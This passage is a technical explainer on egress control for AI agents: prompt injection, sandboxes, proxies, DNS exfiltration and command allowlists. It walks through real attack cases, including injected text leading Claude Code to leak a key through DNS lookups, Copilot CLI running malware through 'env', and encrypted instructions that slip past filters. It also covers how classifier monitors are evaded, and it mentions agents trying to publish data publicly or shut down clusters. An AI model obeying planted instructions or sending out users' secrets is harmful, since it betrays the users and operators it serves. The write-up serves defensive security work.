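# Controlling where AI agents can send data: allowlists, egress proxies, placeholder credentials and fixed action schemas

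## How an agent's command becomes a network request, and how data leaves with it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and continuing until the task is done. Coding assistants work this way, as do assistants that browse the web or sort a mailbox. Many agents have a free-form shell, a tool that runs any command line the model writes. The shell lets an agent do most of what a programmer does at a keyboard, from running tests to downloading a page, but it also lets the agent send a file to any computer on the internet. Egress is the traffic that leaves the agent's environment, and exfiltration is the movement of data to someone who should not have it. Egress control means deciding, outside the model, which destinations that traffic may reach.

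Agents need limits on where they can send data because text in a web page, an email or a source file can steer the language model that reads it. A stranger who writes such text can sometimes choose the agent's next command. If that command can connect to any server, the stranger can also choose where to send the user's files. Every measure against this acts at some point on the path from the model's text to the remote server.

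### From the model's text to the remote server

A language model produces only text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns that text into action. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's loop into six steps. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It may then fetch reference material from a database and reason in writing about what to do next, though some agents skip both steps. The model writes a tool call, made up of a tool's name and its parameters. The execution environment runs the call. The result is added to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output, and the loop starts again.

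Suppose a user asks a coding agent to install a software library, and the model needs the installation guide. The model writes a call to the shell tool with a single parameter, the command `curl` followed by the guide's address. Curl is a common download program, but writing the call doesn't send anything over the network. The harness reads the call, may ask the user for approval, and passes the command to a shell, which runs curl. In a careful setup, curl runs inside a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits a program's access to files and the network.

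Suppose the guide is at the path `/install` on a server named `docs.example`. Networks route traffic by numerical address, so curl first queries the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of server names, for the server's address and opens a connection to it. If the guide's URL specifies HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's request protocol, curl and the server agree on encryption keys, and the server proves with a certificate that it is entitled to the name. Curl then sends the request itself over the encrypted connection. The request contains a method (GET, for fetching), the path, and a few header lines with details such as the program's name. Some kinds of request also have a body. The server returns the page, curl prints it, and the harness adds the printed text to the context. The model reads the guide and writes its next command.

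To fetch a page, an agent first sends out a request, and the sending side fills in nearly all of it. A password can go in the path, a header, the body, or the part of the address after a question mark, where websites usually put search terms. Looking up the site's name also sends text out, because the query contains the name, and an attacker who runs the directory server for a domain receives the queries about it. The receiving end needs no special software, since an ordinary log of incoming requests will record the data. The developer Simon Willison points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that any tool that can make a web request can pass on stolen information, including one that only loads an image or shows the user a link to click.

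### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which words typed into a web form end up running as a database command. Programmers reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the typed words to the database separately, so the words can never become part of the command.

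Language models have no equivalent. Wang and colleagues trace the vulnerability to a lack of privilege separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls deserve different levels of trust, yet they share one context. The harness puts markers between them, but the model processes everything as one sequence, and planted text can imitate trusted text.

Making the model ignore every instruction that arrives in a tool result would break a good deal of ordinary work. For example, a user who asks an agent to set up a project according to its documentation wants the agent to follow instructions in a file. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks. They argue that existing benchmarks largely omit them, which makes defences that suppress what the agent reads look better than they are. They tested eight defences with such tasks included. None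 combined trustworthiness, usefulness and low delay, and some that police the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent. The difficulty is not only one of engineering, because a legitimate instruction in a file can look exactly like a malicious one and differ only in whether the user would have wanted the result.

The user does not have to open anything suspicious, because many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any link that comes up in conversation and put the page's title and description into the context. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) got a small open model to leak data through such previews. In *Silent Egress*, they call this implicit prompt injection, because the planted text enters through routine software behaviour that the user neither requested nor saw. The page can look normal to a human reader, since the instruction can be in a description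 field that browsers do not display.

Lan and colleagues describe the result using an old idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program with legitimate authority that another party misdirects. The agent is allowed to read the user's files and use the network, and the author of a web page, who is allowed to do neither, can get the agent to do both. In the traditional version, the program cannot tell which party it is serving. Lan and colleagues argue that with an agent, it is unclear what the user meant, because the model cannot reliably tell a request to fetch a page from an instruction inside that page.

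Conventional access control does little to prevent this theft. The agent's program runs under the user's account, and it opens a file and makes a connection that the user's permissions allow, so it breaks no operating system rule. A check on the agent's final answer can also miss the theft, because the data leaves during an intermediate step and the summary the user asked for may still be good.

### How often models still follow planted instructions

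Developers train models to resist injection, and resistance has improved quickly. In February 2026, an attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts when the model used a graphical interface without extra safeguards. VentureBeat reported these figures from the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes a model's test results. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. By July, according to The Decoder, no attack had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time with Opus 5, compared with 5.5% with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed in September, reports results similar to or better than those of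 Opus 5 on every injection test.

Attacks succeed more often in tests that use new ones. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, plants attacks modelled on real incidents in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacks aim at serious outcomes, including data theft and ransomware. They succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The average across the original 21 models was 34.9%, and the rate for Grok 4.5 was 91.4%. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in high figures and set out to build attacks that work on the strongest models. The margins of error are also wide. Gemini's is plus or minus 2.2 points, so its true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 4.6%. But real attackers also set out to build attacks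 that work, so this kind of test is arguably closer to what a defender faces than a fixed set of known attacks.

Even the best of these rates is poor protection on its own, because attackers can plant text with little effort and one page can reach many agents. If a 2.4% rate held in practice, a page read by a thousand agents would capture about 24 of them. Willison similarly criticizes products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

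### The three conditions for theft

An attacker can use an injection to steal data from an agent only if the agent has all three capabilities in what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate with the outside.

A coding agent can't easily do without access to code or to text written by strangers. It is useless if it can't read the code, and without outside text it can't consult documentation, bug reports or other people's libraries. Its outside communication is easier to restrict, because a typical task needs only a few destinations. The agent may have to reach a code host, a package registry and the service that runs the model, but it has no reason to contact a server set up last week.

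Restricting egress also means the defender doesn't have to recognise the injection. Suppose the installation guide contains planted text telling the agent to send a file of keys to the attacker's server, and the model obeys it. The model writes the command, the harness runs it and curl tries to connect. A program outside the agent's control checks the destination against a list of permitted ones and refuses the connection because the server isn't listed. Blocking that server doesn't depend on anyone judging what the text meant or what the user intended, or on how often the model obeys planted text.

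Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023, and notes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a similar approach in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Its sandbox lets commands reach only approved servers, so an agent under an attacker's influence cannot contact the attacker's machine. The sandbox also restricts file access. Anthropic says both restrictions are needed, because an agent with unrestricted access to files could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

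Anthropic goes further and describes a successful injection as fully isolated, which slightly overstates what the mechanism does. An agent can still damage any files it is allowed to write to and send data to any approved server. In one of Willison's examples, a connector for the code-hosting service GitHub could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and could also publish proposed changes. This one tool met all three conditions, and the stolen code would have left through GitHub itself, so an allowlist that included GitHub would not have stopped it. Egress control therefore narrows the third condition but does not remove it unless it cuts off the network entirely.

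### Secrets and ordinary data

Attackers want both reusable secrets and ordinary data from an agent's environment. The secrets include passwords, the keys that programs present to online services, and the access tokens that stand in for a login. The ordinary data includes source code, customer records and correspondence. A single attack can target both. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, records a 2025 demonstration by PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming environment. Instructions hidden in one-pixel type in an online integration guide led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace. The agent then sent them out by having a second agent open a malicious site in a browser.

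The distinction matters because a stolen secret and a stolen file do different damage. Someone who steals a secret such as an SSH key, a file that administrators use to log in to remote machines, can use it from their own computer, outside any sandbox and long after the agent's session has ended. The key stops working once the owner cancels it. A stolen customer list doesn't give the thief access to anything, but nobody can cancel it, so the loss is complete as soon as the copy arrives.

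Keys and code also differ in what the agent needs. To use a service, an agent must send requests that carry a valid key, but it doesn't need to see the key. With placeholder credentials, a program outside the sandbox adds the real key on the way out. Anthropic does something similar in the web version of Claude Code. The agent's git client, the program that exchanges code with GitHub, holds only a limited credential of its own, and an outside service checks each operation and attaches the real GitHub token. This approach doesn't work for code, because the agent has to read the code to change it, and a misdirected agent can try to send whatever it can read. A defence can therefore protect every key in the system without protecting the files.

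### What the attacker controls

The attacker considered here is an outsider with modest means who controls some text that the agent will read, such as a web page, a comment on a bug report, an email or a file in a public library. Lan and colleagues assume the attacker can also set up redirects and manipulate search rankings to make an agent more likely to find the page. The attacker doesn't need to know the model, its instructions or the user's history, because injection patterns that work on one system often work on others. The attacker cannot alter the agent's software, read the user's encrypted connections or insert messages into the conversation. The user's machine, the harness and any control point outside the sandbox still work as their owners intended.

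The attacker also needs somewhere to receive the data. The simplest place is their own server, which an allowlist will normally exclude. An account on a service the agent is already allowed to use can work just as well, and many code hosts and file-sharing sites let anyone open one for free. A defender should also assume that the injection works. After that, the attacker may control any command the agent writes, including commands that probe for gaps in the controls, and the restrictions have to hold against all of them.

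## Why a shell command does not reveal where it will send data

A command line only starts a program, and the program often determines where to send data after it is running. The harness therefore can't reliably control where data goes by reading the command beforehand and refusing any server name that isn't approved. That check would work for `curl https://docs.example/install`, which includes the server's name, but it fails for many other commands.

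### Where the address comes from

A shell rewrites a command before running it. In `curl "$DOCS_URL"`, the shell replaces the variable `DOCS_URL` with its value at that moment. The shell can also run one command and insert its output into another, so part of an address can come from a file, a calculation or another server's reply. The line that the harness checks doesn't contain these substituted values.

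Many commands also start other programs. `make test` runs whatever the project's makefile lists under "test". Package installers such as Python's pip download code written by strangers and may run some of it during installation. Each of these programs can open network connections that don't appear in the original command.

A command can also get its destination from a configuration file. For example, `git push origin main` sends a programmer's latest changes to a server nicknamed "origin", and git looks up the nickname in a settings file inside the project folder. In one folder "origin" may be the company's private code server, and in another a public repository on GitHub, so the same command can keep the code inside the company or let anyone read it. Even a command that includes the full address may send data elsewhere, because git can be configured to replace one address with another before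 it connects.

Even a checker that also reads the scripts and settings can't always tell where a command will send data, because Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding from a program's text whether it will contact a given server. A checker can stay safe by refusing every command whose destination it can't determine, but then it has to refuse test suites, builds and package installers, which make up much of a coding agent's work. Practical checkers therefore let through commands whose destination they don't know.

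### Lists of permitted and forbidden commands

The simplest filter compares a command with a list of permitted commands and a list of forbidden ones. The harness runs permitted commands without asking, refuses forbidden ones and asks the user about the rest. SpecterOps' *An Evening with Claude (Code)* (2025) describes a more elaborate filter in Claude Code, which combined text patterns with a second, smaller model, Haiku. Haiku extracted the command's prefix (`cat` from `cat foo.txt`) and looked for any trick that would run something other than that prefix. This second layer helped when a file-search command with a disguised option for launching other programs matched the text pattern but still failed the overall check. But a prefix identifies a program, not where it sends data, so `git push` has the same prefix wherever the code goes.

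Claude Code normally asked before running a shell command, but it ran commands on a built-in safe list without asking. That list caused the flaw recorded as CVE-2025-55284 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, a post by the researcher who found the flaw, describes how he located the list in the program's source and had Claude look for entries that an attacker could abuse. Claude picked out `ping`, `nslookup`, `host` and `dig`. Anthropic presumably counted these as safe because administrators use them to diagnose network faults and none is meant for changing or uploading files.

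However, all four look up server names, so a secret written into a name leaves the machine with the lookup, even if no connection follows. In the researcher's test, text planted in a source file led Claude Code to take a key from the project's `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and ping a name containing that key. No approval prompt appeared. Claude had refused when he asked for this directly, and had also refused to contact domains known from security testing. It complied once the command disguised which file it read and used an unremarkable domain.

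The researcher reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and proposed removing the four commands from the list so that the user would have to approve them. Anthropic reported it fixed on 6 June, and versions from 1.0.4 onwards include the fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and rates its severity as high (7.1 out of 10). A shorter list closes this route, but almost any program that uses the network also looks up domain names, so the lookups themselves need to be controlled on the network.

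PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI downloads and executes malware* describes a similar mistake in GitHub's command-line coding agent. Copilot's built-in list of read-only commands included `env`, which programmers mostly use to print environment variables. But `env` can also start another program, and Copilot didn't ask for approval when `env` was used that way. So instructions in a cloned repository's README could make the agent download and run malware.

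More checks don't necessarily fix this. Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* covers Elad Meged's attacks on Claude Code's GitHub Action, the version that runs inside GitHub's automation service. Anthropic had 23 checks for command injection. They allowed one git option as harmless text, but git interpreted that text as the path of a program and ran it. As in the `env` case, the filter and the program interpreted the same words differently, and the program's interpretation determined what ran. Anthropic then removed the agent's shell access, but Meged got secrets out through read commands that still ran without approval.

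Lists of forbidden commands are weaker still, because most forbidden programs have substitutes. A rule against curl does not stop a few lines of Python from downloading the same page. Using a model to check long commands also costs money. According to *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* by Adversa AI, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, Claude Code silently stopped applying its forbidden-command rules to chains of more than 50 commands because the checks used too many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

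### A repository with no malicious code

In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated how to take over a developer's computer using a repository in which no file contained the harmful command. The developer only asked Claude Code to get the freshly copied project running.

Claude Code read the setup notes, which listed two ordinary steps, installing the required packages and running an initialisation command. It installed the packages and tried to use the program, which stopped with an error message that it needed initialising, along with the command to run. Claude Code ran that command, which started a script in the repository. The script looked up a DNS text record, a free-form field that a domain's owner can fill with anything, and ran its contents as a command. This opened a connection from the developer's machine to the attacker's server, through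 which the attacker could run commands as the developer and read every key stored in the session. The developer's terminal showed two lines, one announcing the initialisation and one reporting that the environment was ready.

A careful reviewer could object to the script in the repository, because it ran whatever value a stranger's domain returned. Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that no scanner or human reviewer would catch the attack is therefore too strong. But the reviewer could not have learned from the files what the command would do or which server it would contact. The attacker could also leave a harmless value in the record during a review and change it afterwards, without touching the repository.

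Training a model to resist prompt injection may not help much here either, because the user wanted the agent to follow the setup notes. The error and the fix that Claude Code judged were both plausible, and the fix was three steps removed from the connection.

Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a setup command will actually run, including the scripts it starts and anything those scripts fetch. This would expose a careless attacker, but a more careful one could return a harmless value for the preview and a different one when the command runs, unless the agent runs exactly the copy it showed.

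### Approval by the user

A harness can ask the user to approve each command before running it. In the 0DIN demonstration, the user would have seen the project's own documented setup command, and most people would reasonably have approved it. People who have to click "approve" many times also stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

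Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do object when a question is less routine.

Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real developers may refuse more often, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. But even if developers refused three times as often, they would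 still approve most of the dangerous commands.

Tired users also switch the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is hardly narrower than allowing any command, since an interpreter can run any program and reach any server. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

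### Copilot CLI without approvals

*Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which Adversa AI asked GitHub Copilot CLI to read a single web page. The agent was in autopilot mode, which carries out steps without stopping for approval. Within 28 seconds, the attacker's server had received the contents of `.env.prod`, a file where many projects keep the passwords and keys of their live systems. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

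The page contained encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them. Adversa AI had shown the technique against the Grok and Gemini assistants earlier in the year. Its *Zero-click Grok data theft* explains that safety filters can't recognise the instructions when they check the page because the text is still encrypted. The model then decrypts the text by running code and treats the result as its own work rather than as someone else's message.

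One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, and two others refused. Adversa points out that when Copilot chooses the model automatically, the user does not see which one is running.

GitHub declined to class the finding as a vulnerability. According to Heaton's account of GitHub's statement to The Register, a technology news site, the company's position is that the user chose to point the agent at untrusted content. This position has some merit, because the agent used only permissions it already had, in a mode meant to run without supervision. Adversa replies, in effect, that the user's choice was poorly informed, because the risk varied greatly with a model the user could not see. Reading unfamiliar web pages is also routine for a coding agent, so a user who avoided untrusted content would lose much of the benefit of autopilot. Whether or not the finding counts as a vulnerability,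 GitHub's answer leaves customers to limit what the agent can read and reach.

### A second model as the judge

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by replacing most of the prompts with a classifier, a model that reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and that the classifier's performance did not decline over a session. It blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked 6 that it had allowed. The gap is too wide to be explained by a favourable choice of test, although Anthropic sells the product and wanted to make the classifier the default.

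The classifier does less well against attacks designed to get past it. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier at first missed 12% of them. Anthropic reduced this to 7%, mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as a repository's state and whether it is public. For a git push, the classifier now also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Part of the improvement therefore came from facts that the command doesn't contain. A git nickname is easy to look up, but there is no similar record of where an unfamiliar script will connect.

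Anthropic cautions that the 7% applies to these deliberately difficult attacks, not to everyday use. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if ten independent attempts each have a 7% chance of success, at least one will succeed about half the time. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and by then the user may be approving almost everything.

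In another test, Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models using the classifier. The test shows little about what the classifier added, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks bypassed and no classifier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol offers a clearer comparison, because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time when OpenAI's own automatic reviewer was on.

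According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the classifier might allow a risky action when the user's intention is ambiguous or when the model knows too little about the environment. An attacker can try to create either situation. Anthropic recommends running the mode in an isolated environment, which implies that the classifier needs other safeguards behind it.

### Catching mistakes and keeping records

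Checks on command text are still useful, because an agent can do damage without any attacker. At Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, and the classifier blocked the attempt. On another occasion, the classifier stopped Claude from shutting down roughly two thousand running units of a computing cluster and deleting training jobs on hundreds of processors. Nobody disguises the command in cases like these, so its text is a fairly good guide to its effect.

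Usage data also suggests this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. The comparison is only suggestive, because a model graded the sessions and users who chose manual approval may differ from those who chose the classifier. Fixed rules can also help with mistakes. A rule against force-deleting a folder will stop an agent that uses the obvious command, though a determined attacker would find another way to delete the files.

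A record of commands also helps an investigator work out what an agent did. Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks* notes that Claude Code keeps an audit log only if the user turns it on. In the 0DIN demonstration, a log of only the agent's commands would have recorded the initialisation step but not the connection that followed, so an investigator would also need network records.

Stored commands also need protection, because people and agents put passwords in them. When a user clicks "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the approved command, including any secret in it, in a settings file that some developers publish with their code. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way across 1,994 public repositories.

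None of these checks can be relied on to keep data in. An attacker who controls the agent can reword a command until a filter, a model or a tired user accepts it, or can move the address into a script or record that none of them examines. The attacker has less freedom once a program tries to connect, because by then the shell has filled in the variables, the scripts have fetched their settings, and the program has to request a connection to a specific destination.

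## Forcing all traffic through one proxy

An egress proxy runs outside the sandbox, receives outgoing connections and decides whether to forward each one. It can check only the connections that reach it, so the sandbox must block every other route to the network.

### Why proxy settings are not enough

Programs usually get a proxy's address from environment variables, which are named values that a program inherits when it starts. `HTTPS_PROXY`, for example, holds the address of the proxy for encrypted web traffic. Curl, npm and git read it and send their requests to that proxy, but the operating system doesn't force them to. The blog post *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by simedw, shows how a few lines of Python can ignore the variable and send data straight to a forbidden server. A misdirected agent could write those lines, or delete the variable and then run curl.

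Some ordinary programs, including plain ssh and most database drivers, also ignore the variables. The variables therefore only help programs that use them find the proxy. The network has to enforce use of the proxy by making every other connection fail.

### Closing the other routes

Linux can place a process in its own network namespace, a separate set of network interfaces and routes. If the namespace has no link to the outside, direct connections fail no matter which program attempts them. The sandbox then needs one opening to reach the proxy, and a Unix socket can provide it. A Unix socket usually appears as a file and lets two programs on the same machine exchange data without using the network, so it works in a namespace with no route out.

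On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing framework, which applies a profile of rules to a process and its children. By default, the profile blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.

An operator can also run the agent in a container, which packages a program with its own files and settings. Docker, a widely used container system, can create an "internal" network with no route to the outside. The operator puts the agent on this network and connects the proxy to both the network and the internet. simedw found several gaps in this arrangement. The agent could still use Docker's own name-lookup service and connect to any other port that the proxy's container exposed. It might also reach services on the host machine through the network's gateway address. Firewall rules written for IPv4, the older internet addressing system, didn't cover traffic using IPv6, the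 newer one. simedw's production system therefore disables IPv6 and adds a firewall that lets the agent open connections only to the proxy's address and port.

An operator can avoid much of that work by giving the sandbox no network. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandboxing system for agents, disables networking in its Docker containers and connects each one to a trusted program outside through a private Unix socket. It can also run agents in virtual machines, which simulate a whole computer. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the virtual machines have no network device and use a direct channel to the host.

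Unix sockets can also undo the isolation. Docker receives commands through a socket on the host, and Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command with access to that socket effectively has access to the whole machine. In Claude Code on Linux, the filter that blocks Unix sockets is optional, so a user can have working network isolation and still leave these sockets accessible.

### One connection through Claude Code

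Suppose a user has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, which is off by default, and the agent runs `curl https://docs.example/install` on a Linux machine. Claude Code starts the command through bubblewrap, which sets up the isolated environment. Curl reads `HTTPS_PROXY`, connects to the local address given there and requests a connection to `docs.example`. A relay program called socat carries the request out of the sandbox to the proxy, which runs on the user's machine. The proxy compares the server's name with its lists of denied and allowed hosts. If the host is approved, the proxy looks up its address, checks that the address is acceptable and connects. By default, it then passes the encrypted data back and forth without reading it.

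The list of allowed hosts starts empty. When a command needs a new host, Claude Code normally prompts the user, who can approve it for the session or permanently. In auto mode, Claude lists the hosts a command needs when it writes the command, and the classifier reviews the hosts and the command together. An approval lasts only while that command runs. An organisation can set a strict allowlist, which makes the proxy block unlisted hosts without asking for approval.

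Users can easily weaken these controls. If they bypass permission checks, as many do, the proxy lets commands reach unlisted hosts unless a strict allowlist is in force. Claude can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. The retry normally needs approval, but a standing rule that approves the command also approves the retry. A user who has pre-approved all Python commands may therefore have given them unrestricted network access. A setting turns these retries off.

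Programs that ignore the proxy variables can't connect from this sandbox, even to an approved host. For a database client, Anthropic suggests excluding the command from the sandbox, which gives the command the user's full access, with no network restriction.

### One connection through OpenShell

OpenShell intercepts connections whether or not a program reads the proxy variables. When curl tries to connect, it makes a system call, a request to the operating system's kernel. A Linux feature called seccomp holds the call and notifies OpenShell's runtime, which identifies the program that made it. The runtime passes the request to the supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox. NVIDIA describes the channel between the runtime and the supervisor as the only way out of the sandbox for the agent's programs.

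The supervisor then looks for a policy entry that matches the destination host, the port and the calling program. If no entry matches, it refuses the connection and shows the request to the operator, who can add the destination to the policy. If an entry matches, the proxy looks up the host's address and connects only if it is not a forbidden internal address. Database clients can work under this design because an operator can approve a destination for non-web traffic.

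Claude Code applies its allowlist to every sandboxed command, whereas OpenShell specifies which programs can reach each destination. An example in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* lets only pip and uv, two Python package installers, reach the servers of PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. If the agent tried to upload a file to PyPI with curl, the supervisor would refuse the connection even though the host is approved.

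An attacker might try to get around this by replacing an approved program with a different one under the same name. OpenShell therefore computes a SHA-256 digest, a fingerprint of the file's contents, when it first observes the program running, and refuses later connections if the digest changes. This check would miss a program replaced before its first run, but the folders that hold system programs are read-only by default.

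Program binding gives less protection against an agent that misuses an approved program. If git may reach a code host, the agent can run git with any arguments. A rule that lists Python covers every script run with Python. OpenShell can also authorise a connection based on the program that started the caller, so code that an installer launches may inherit the installer's access. Program binding works best against a program that nobody expected to use the network, such as a tool hidden in a downloaded package.

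### Name lookups as a channel

A sandbox that blocks every connection can still leak data if its programs can look up server names. An attacker could use the flaw in Claude Code's list of safe commands to steal a key this way, by having a command look up a name under the attacker's domain with the key written into it.

One DNS lookup can carry only a small amount of data. The DNS standard, RFC 1035, limits each part of a name between dots to 63 bytes and the whole name to 255 bytes, or 253 characters as people write it. After allowing for the attacker's domain and for encoding the data in letters and digits, about 140 bytes remain. Many API keys are short enough to fit in that space. A one-megabyte file would take roughly 7,000 lookups, which is slow and conspicuous but possible if nobody limits the number of lookups.

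NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends restricting DNS lookups to trusted servers. This stops an agent from sending queries directly to a server the attacker chooses. But a trusted server will normally pass on a query about the attacker's domain, so it also has to filter queries by domain name.

A more complete solution is to block DNS lookups in the sandbox and have the proxy do them. simedw's firewall drops all DNS traffic, and programs get the proxy's address from a local file. A program then sends the proxy the name of the server it needs to reach. The proxy must check the name before looking it up, as Claude Code's and OpenShell's proxies do. A name that contains a secret and ends in an unlisted domain fails the check, so no query about it leaves the machine.

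Other kinds of traffic can also carry data. Ping uses ICMP, a protocol for network diagnostics, and some newer web connections use UDP instead of the usual TCP. Neither Claude Code's sandbox nor simedw's firewall lets ICMP or UDP out.

### Internal addresses behind approved names

The owner of an approved domain chooses the address that its name returns and can change it at any time, even to the address of a machine inside the defender's own network. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and can often reach machines that the sandbox cannot, such as a company's internal servers. Unless the proxy checks the address, the agent could reach those machines through it.

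Cloud metadata servers are a particularly valuable target. Major cloud providers run them at the address 169.254.169.254 to give a virtual machine information about itself. On Amazon EC2, the server can also provide temporary credentials for the machine's cloud account. If an approved domain name pointed to this address, an agent might obtain those credentials with ordinary web requests.

The proxy therefore has to look up the name, check the resulting address, and then connect to that same address. Otherwise an attacker can use DNS rebinding, where the attacker's DNS server returns a harmless address for the check and an internal one for the connection. simedw's proxy prevents this by connecting only to the address it has checked.

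The three systems block different addresses. simedw's proxy rejects a name if any of its addresses is not publicly reachable, which also blocks a company's internal services. OpenShell lets an operator approve an internal service by its exact name, but always blocks the metadata address and loopback addresses, which a computer uses to connect to itself. Claude Code refuses a name that resolves only to local addresses of these kinds, but lets approved names reach a company's private network. Anthropic acknowledges that before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an approved name resolved to.

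The check doesn't cover connections that Claude Code forwards through a company's own proxy, because that proxy looks up the name. It also doesn't apply when a command requests a numerical address directly. In that case, only the allowlist and the user's permission settings determine whether the connection is allowed, so an operator who approves whole ranges of addresses could expose the metadata server by accident.

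Trusting the model to refuse unauthorised requests is not a reliable substitute for a proxy. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built a web application with an AI agent and tried to make the agent send unauthorised requests from the application's server. They tested seven models in five scenarios and found that susceptibility varied substantially between models. They attributed the vulnerability to the surrounding application, which let the model make such requests.

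### Tools that run outside the boundary

A sandbox restricts only the processes inside it, and an agent usually has tools that run elsewhere. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The tools that read and edit files run outside it, as does WebFetch, which downloads web pages. Permission rules govern these tools, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains has no effect on WebFetch. An agent that can't send a secret with curl can still put the secret in a URL and fetch it with WebFetch, if a permission rule allows the fetch.

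Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that the built-in tools are treated differently because they don't start arbitrary programs, so rules about paths and domains can control them. That reasoning doesn't apply to tool servers, which are separate programs that give an agent extra abilities, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Local tool servers run on the host with the user's full access, as do hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as after an edit.

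An agent that can edit hook settings can make its own code run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA therefore recommends blocking agents from changing these settings, even with the user's approval. Claude Code's sandbox blocks shell commands from writing to most of its settings files, but only while file restrictions are on. Someone who turns those off to get a build working may also weaken the network restrictions.

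Excluding a command from the sandbox carries a similar risk. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so users may exclude `docker compose`, which starts containers according to a file in the project. The agent can write instructions in that file from inside the sandbox and have Docker run them outside the sandbox, subject only to any approval the excluded command still needs.

Running an agent in a virtual machine may not capture all of its traffic, because some of its tools can run on the host. Docker Sandboxes runs agents in virtual machines, but Docker notes that local MCP servers registered through its gateway run on the host. Browsers need the same attention, because an embedded browser on the host has its own internet connection. In the attack on Google's Antigravity, the stolen data left through a browser that a second agent controlled. When Claude Code operates applications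 on the user's screen, it also uses the real desktop, not an isolated one.

Putting the whole agent inside the boundary closes most of these gaps. Anthropic offers a separate sandbox runtime that encloses the Claude Code process and its file tools, hooks and local tool servers. A container or virtual machine can do the same. The agent must then also reach its model through the boundary, so the allowlist must include the model provider's server. Anthropic doesn't consider the sandbox for shell commands enough on its own for fully unattended work.

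### Failures of configuration

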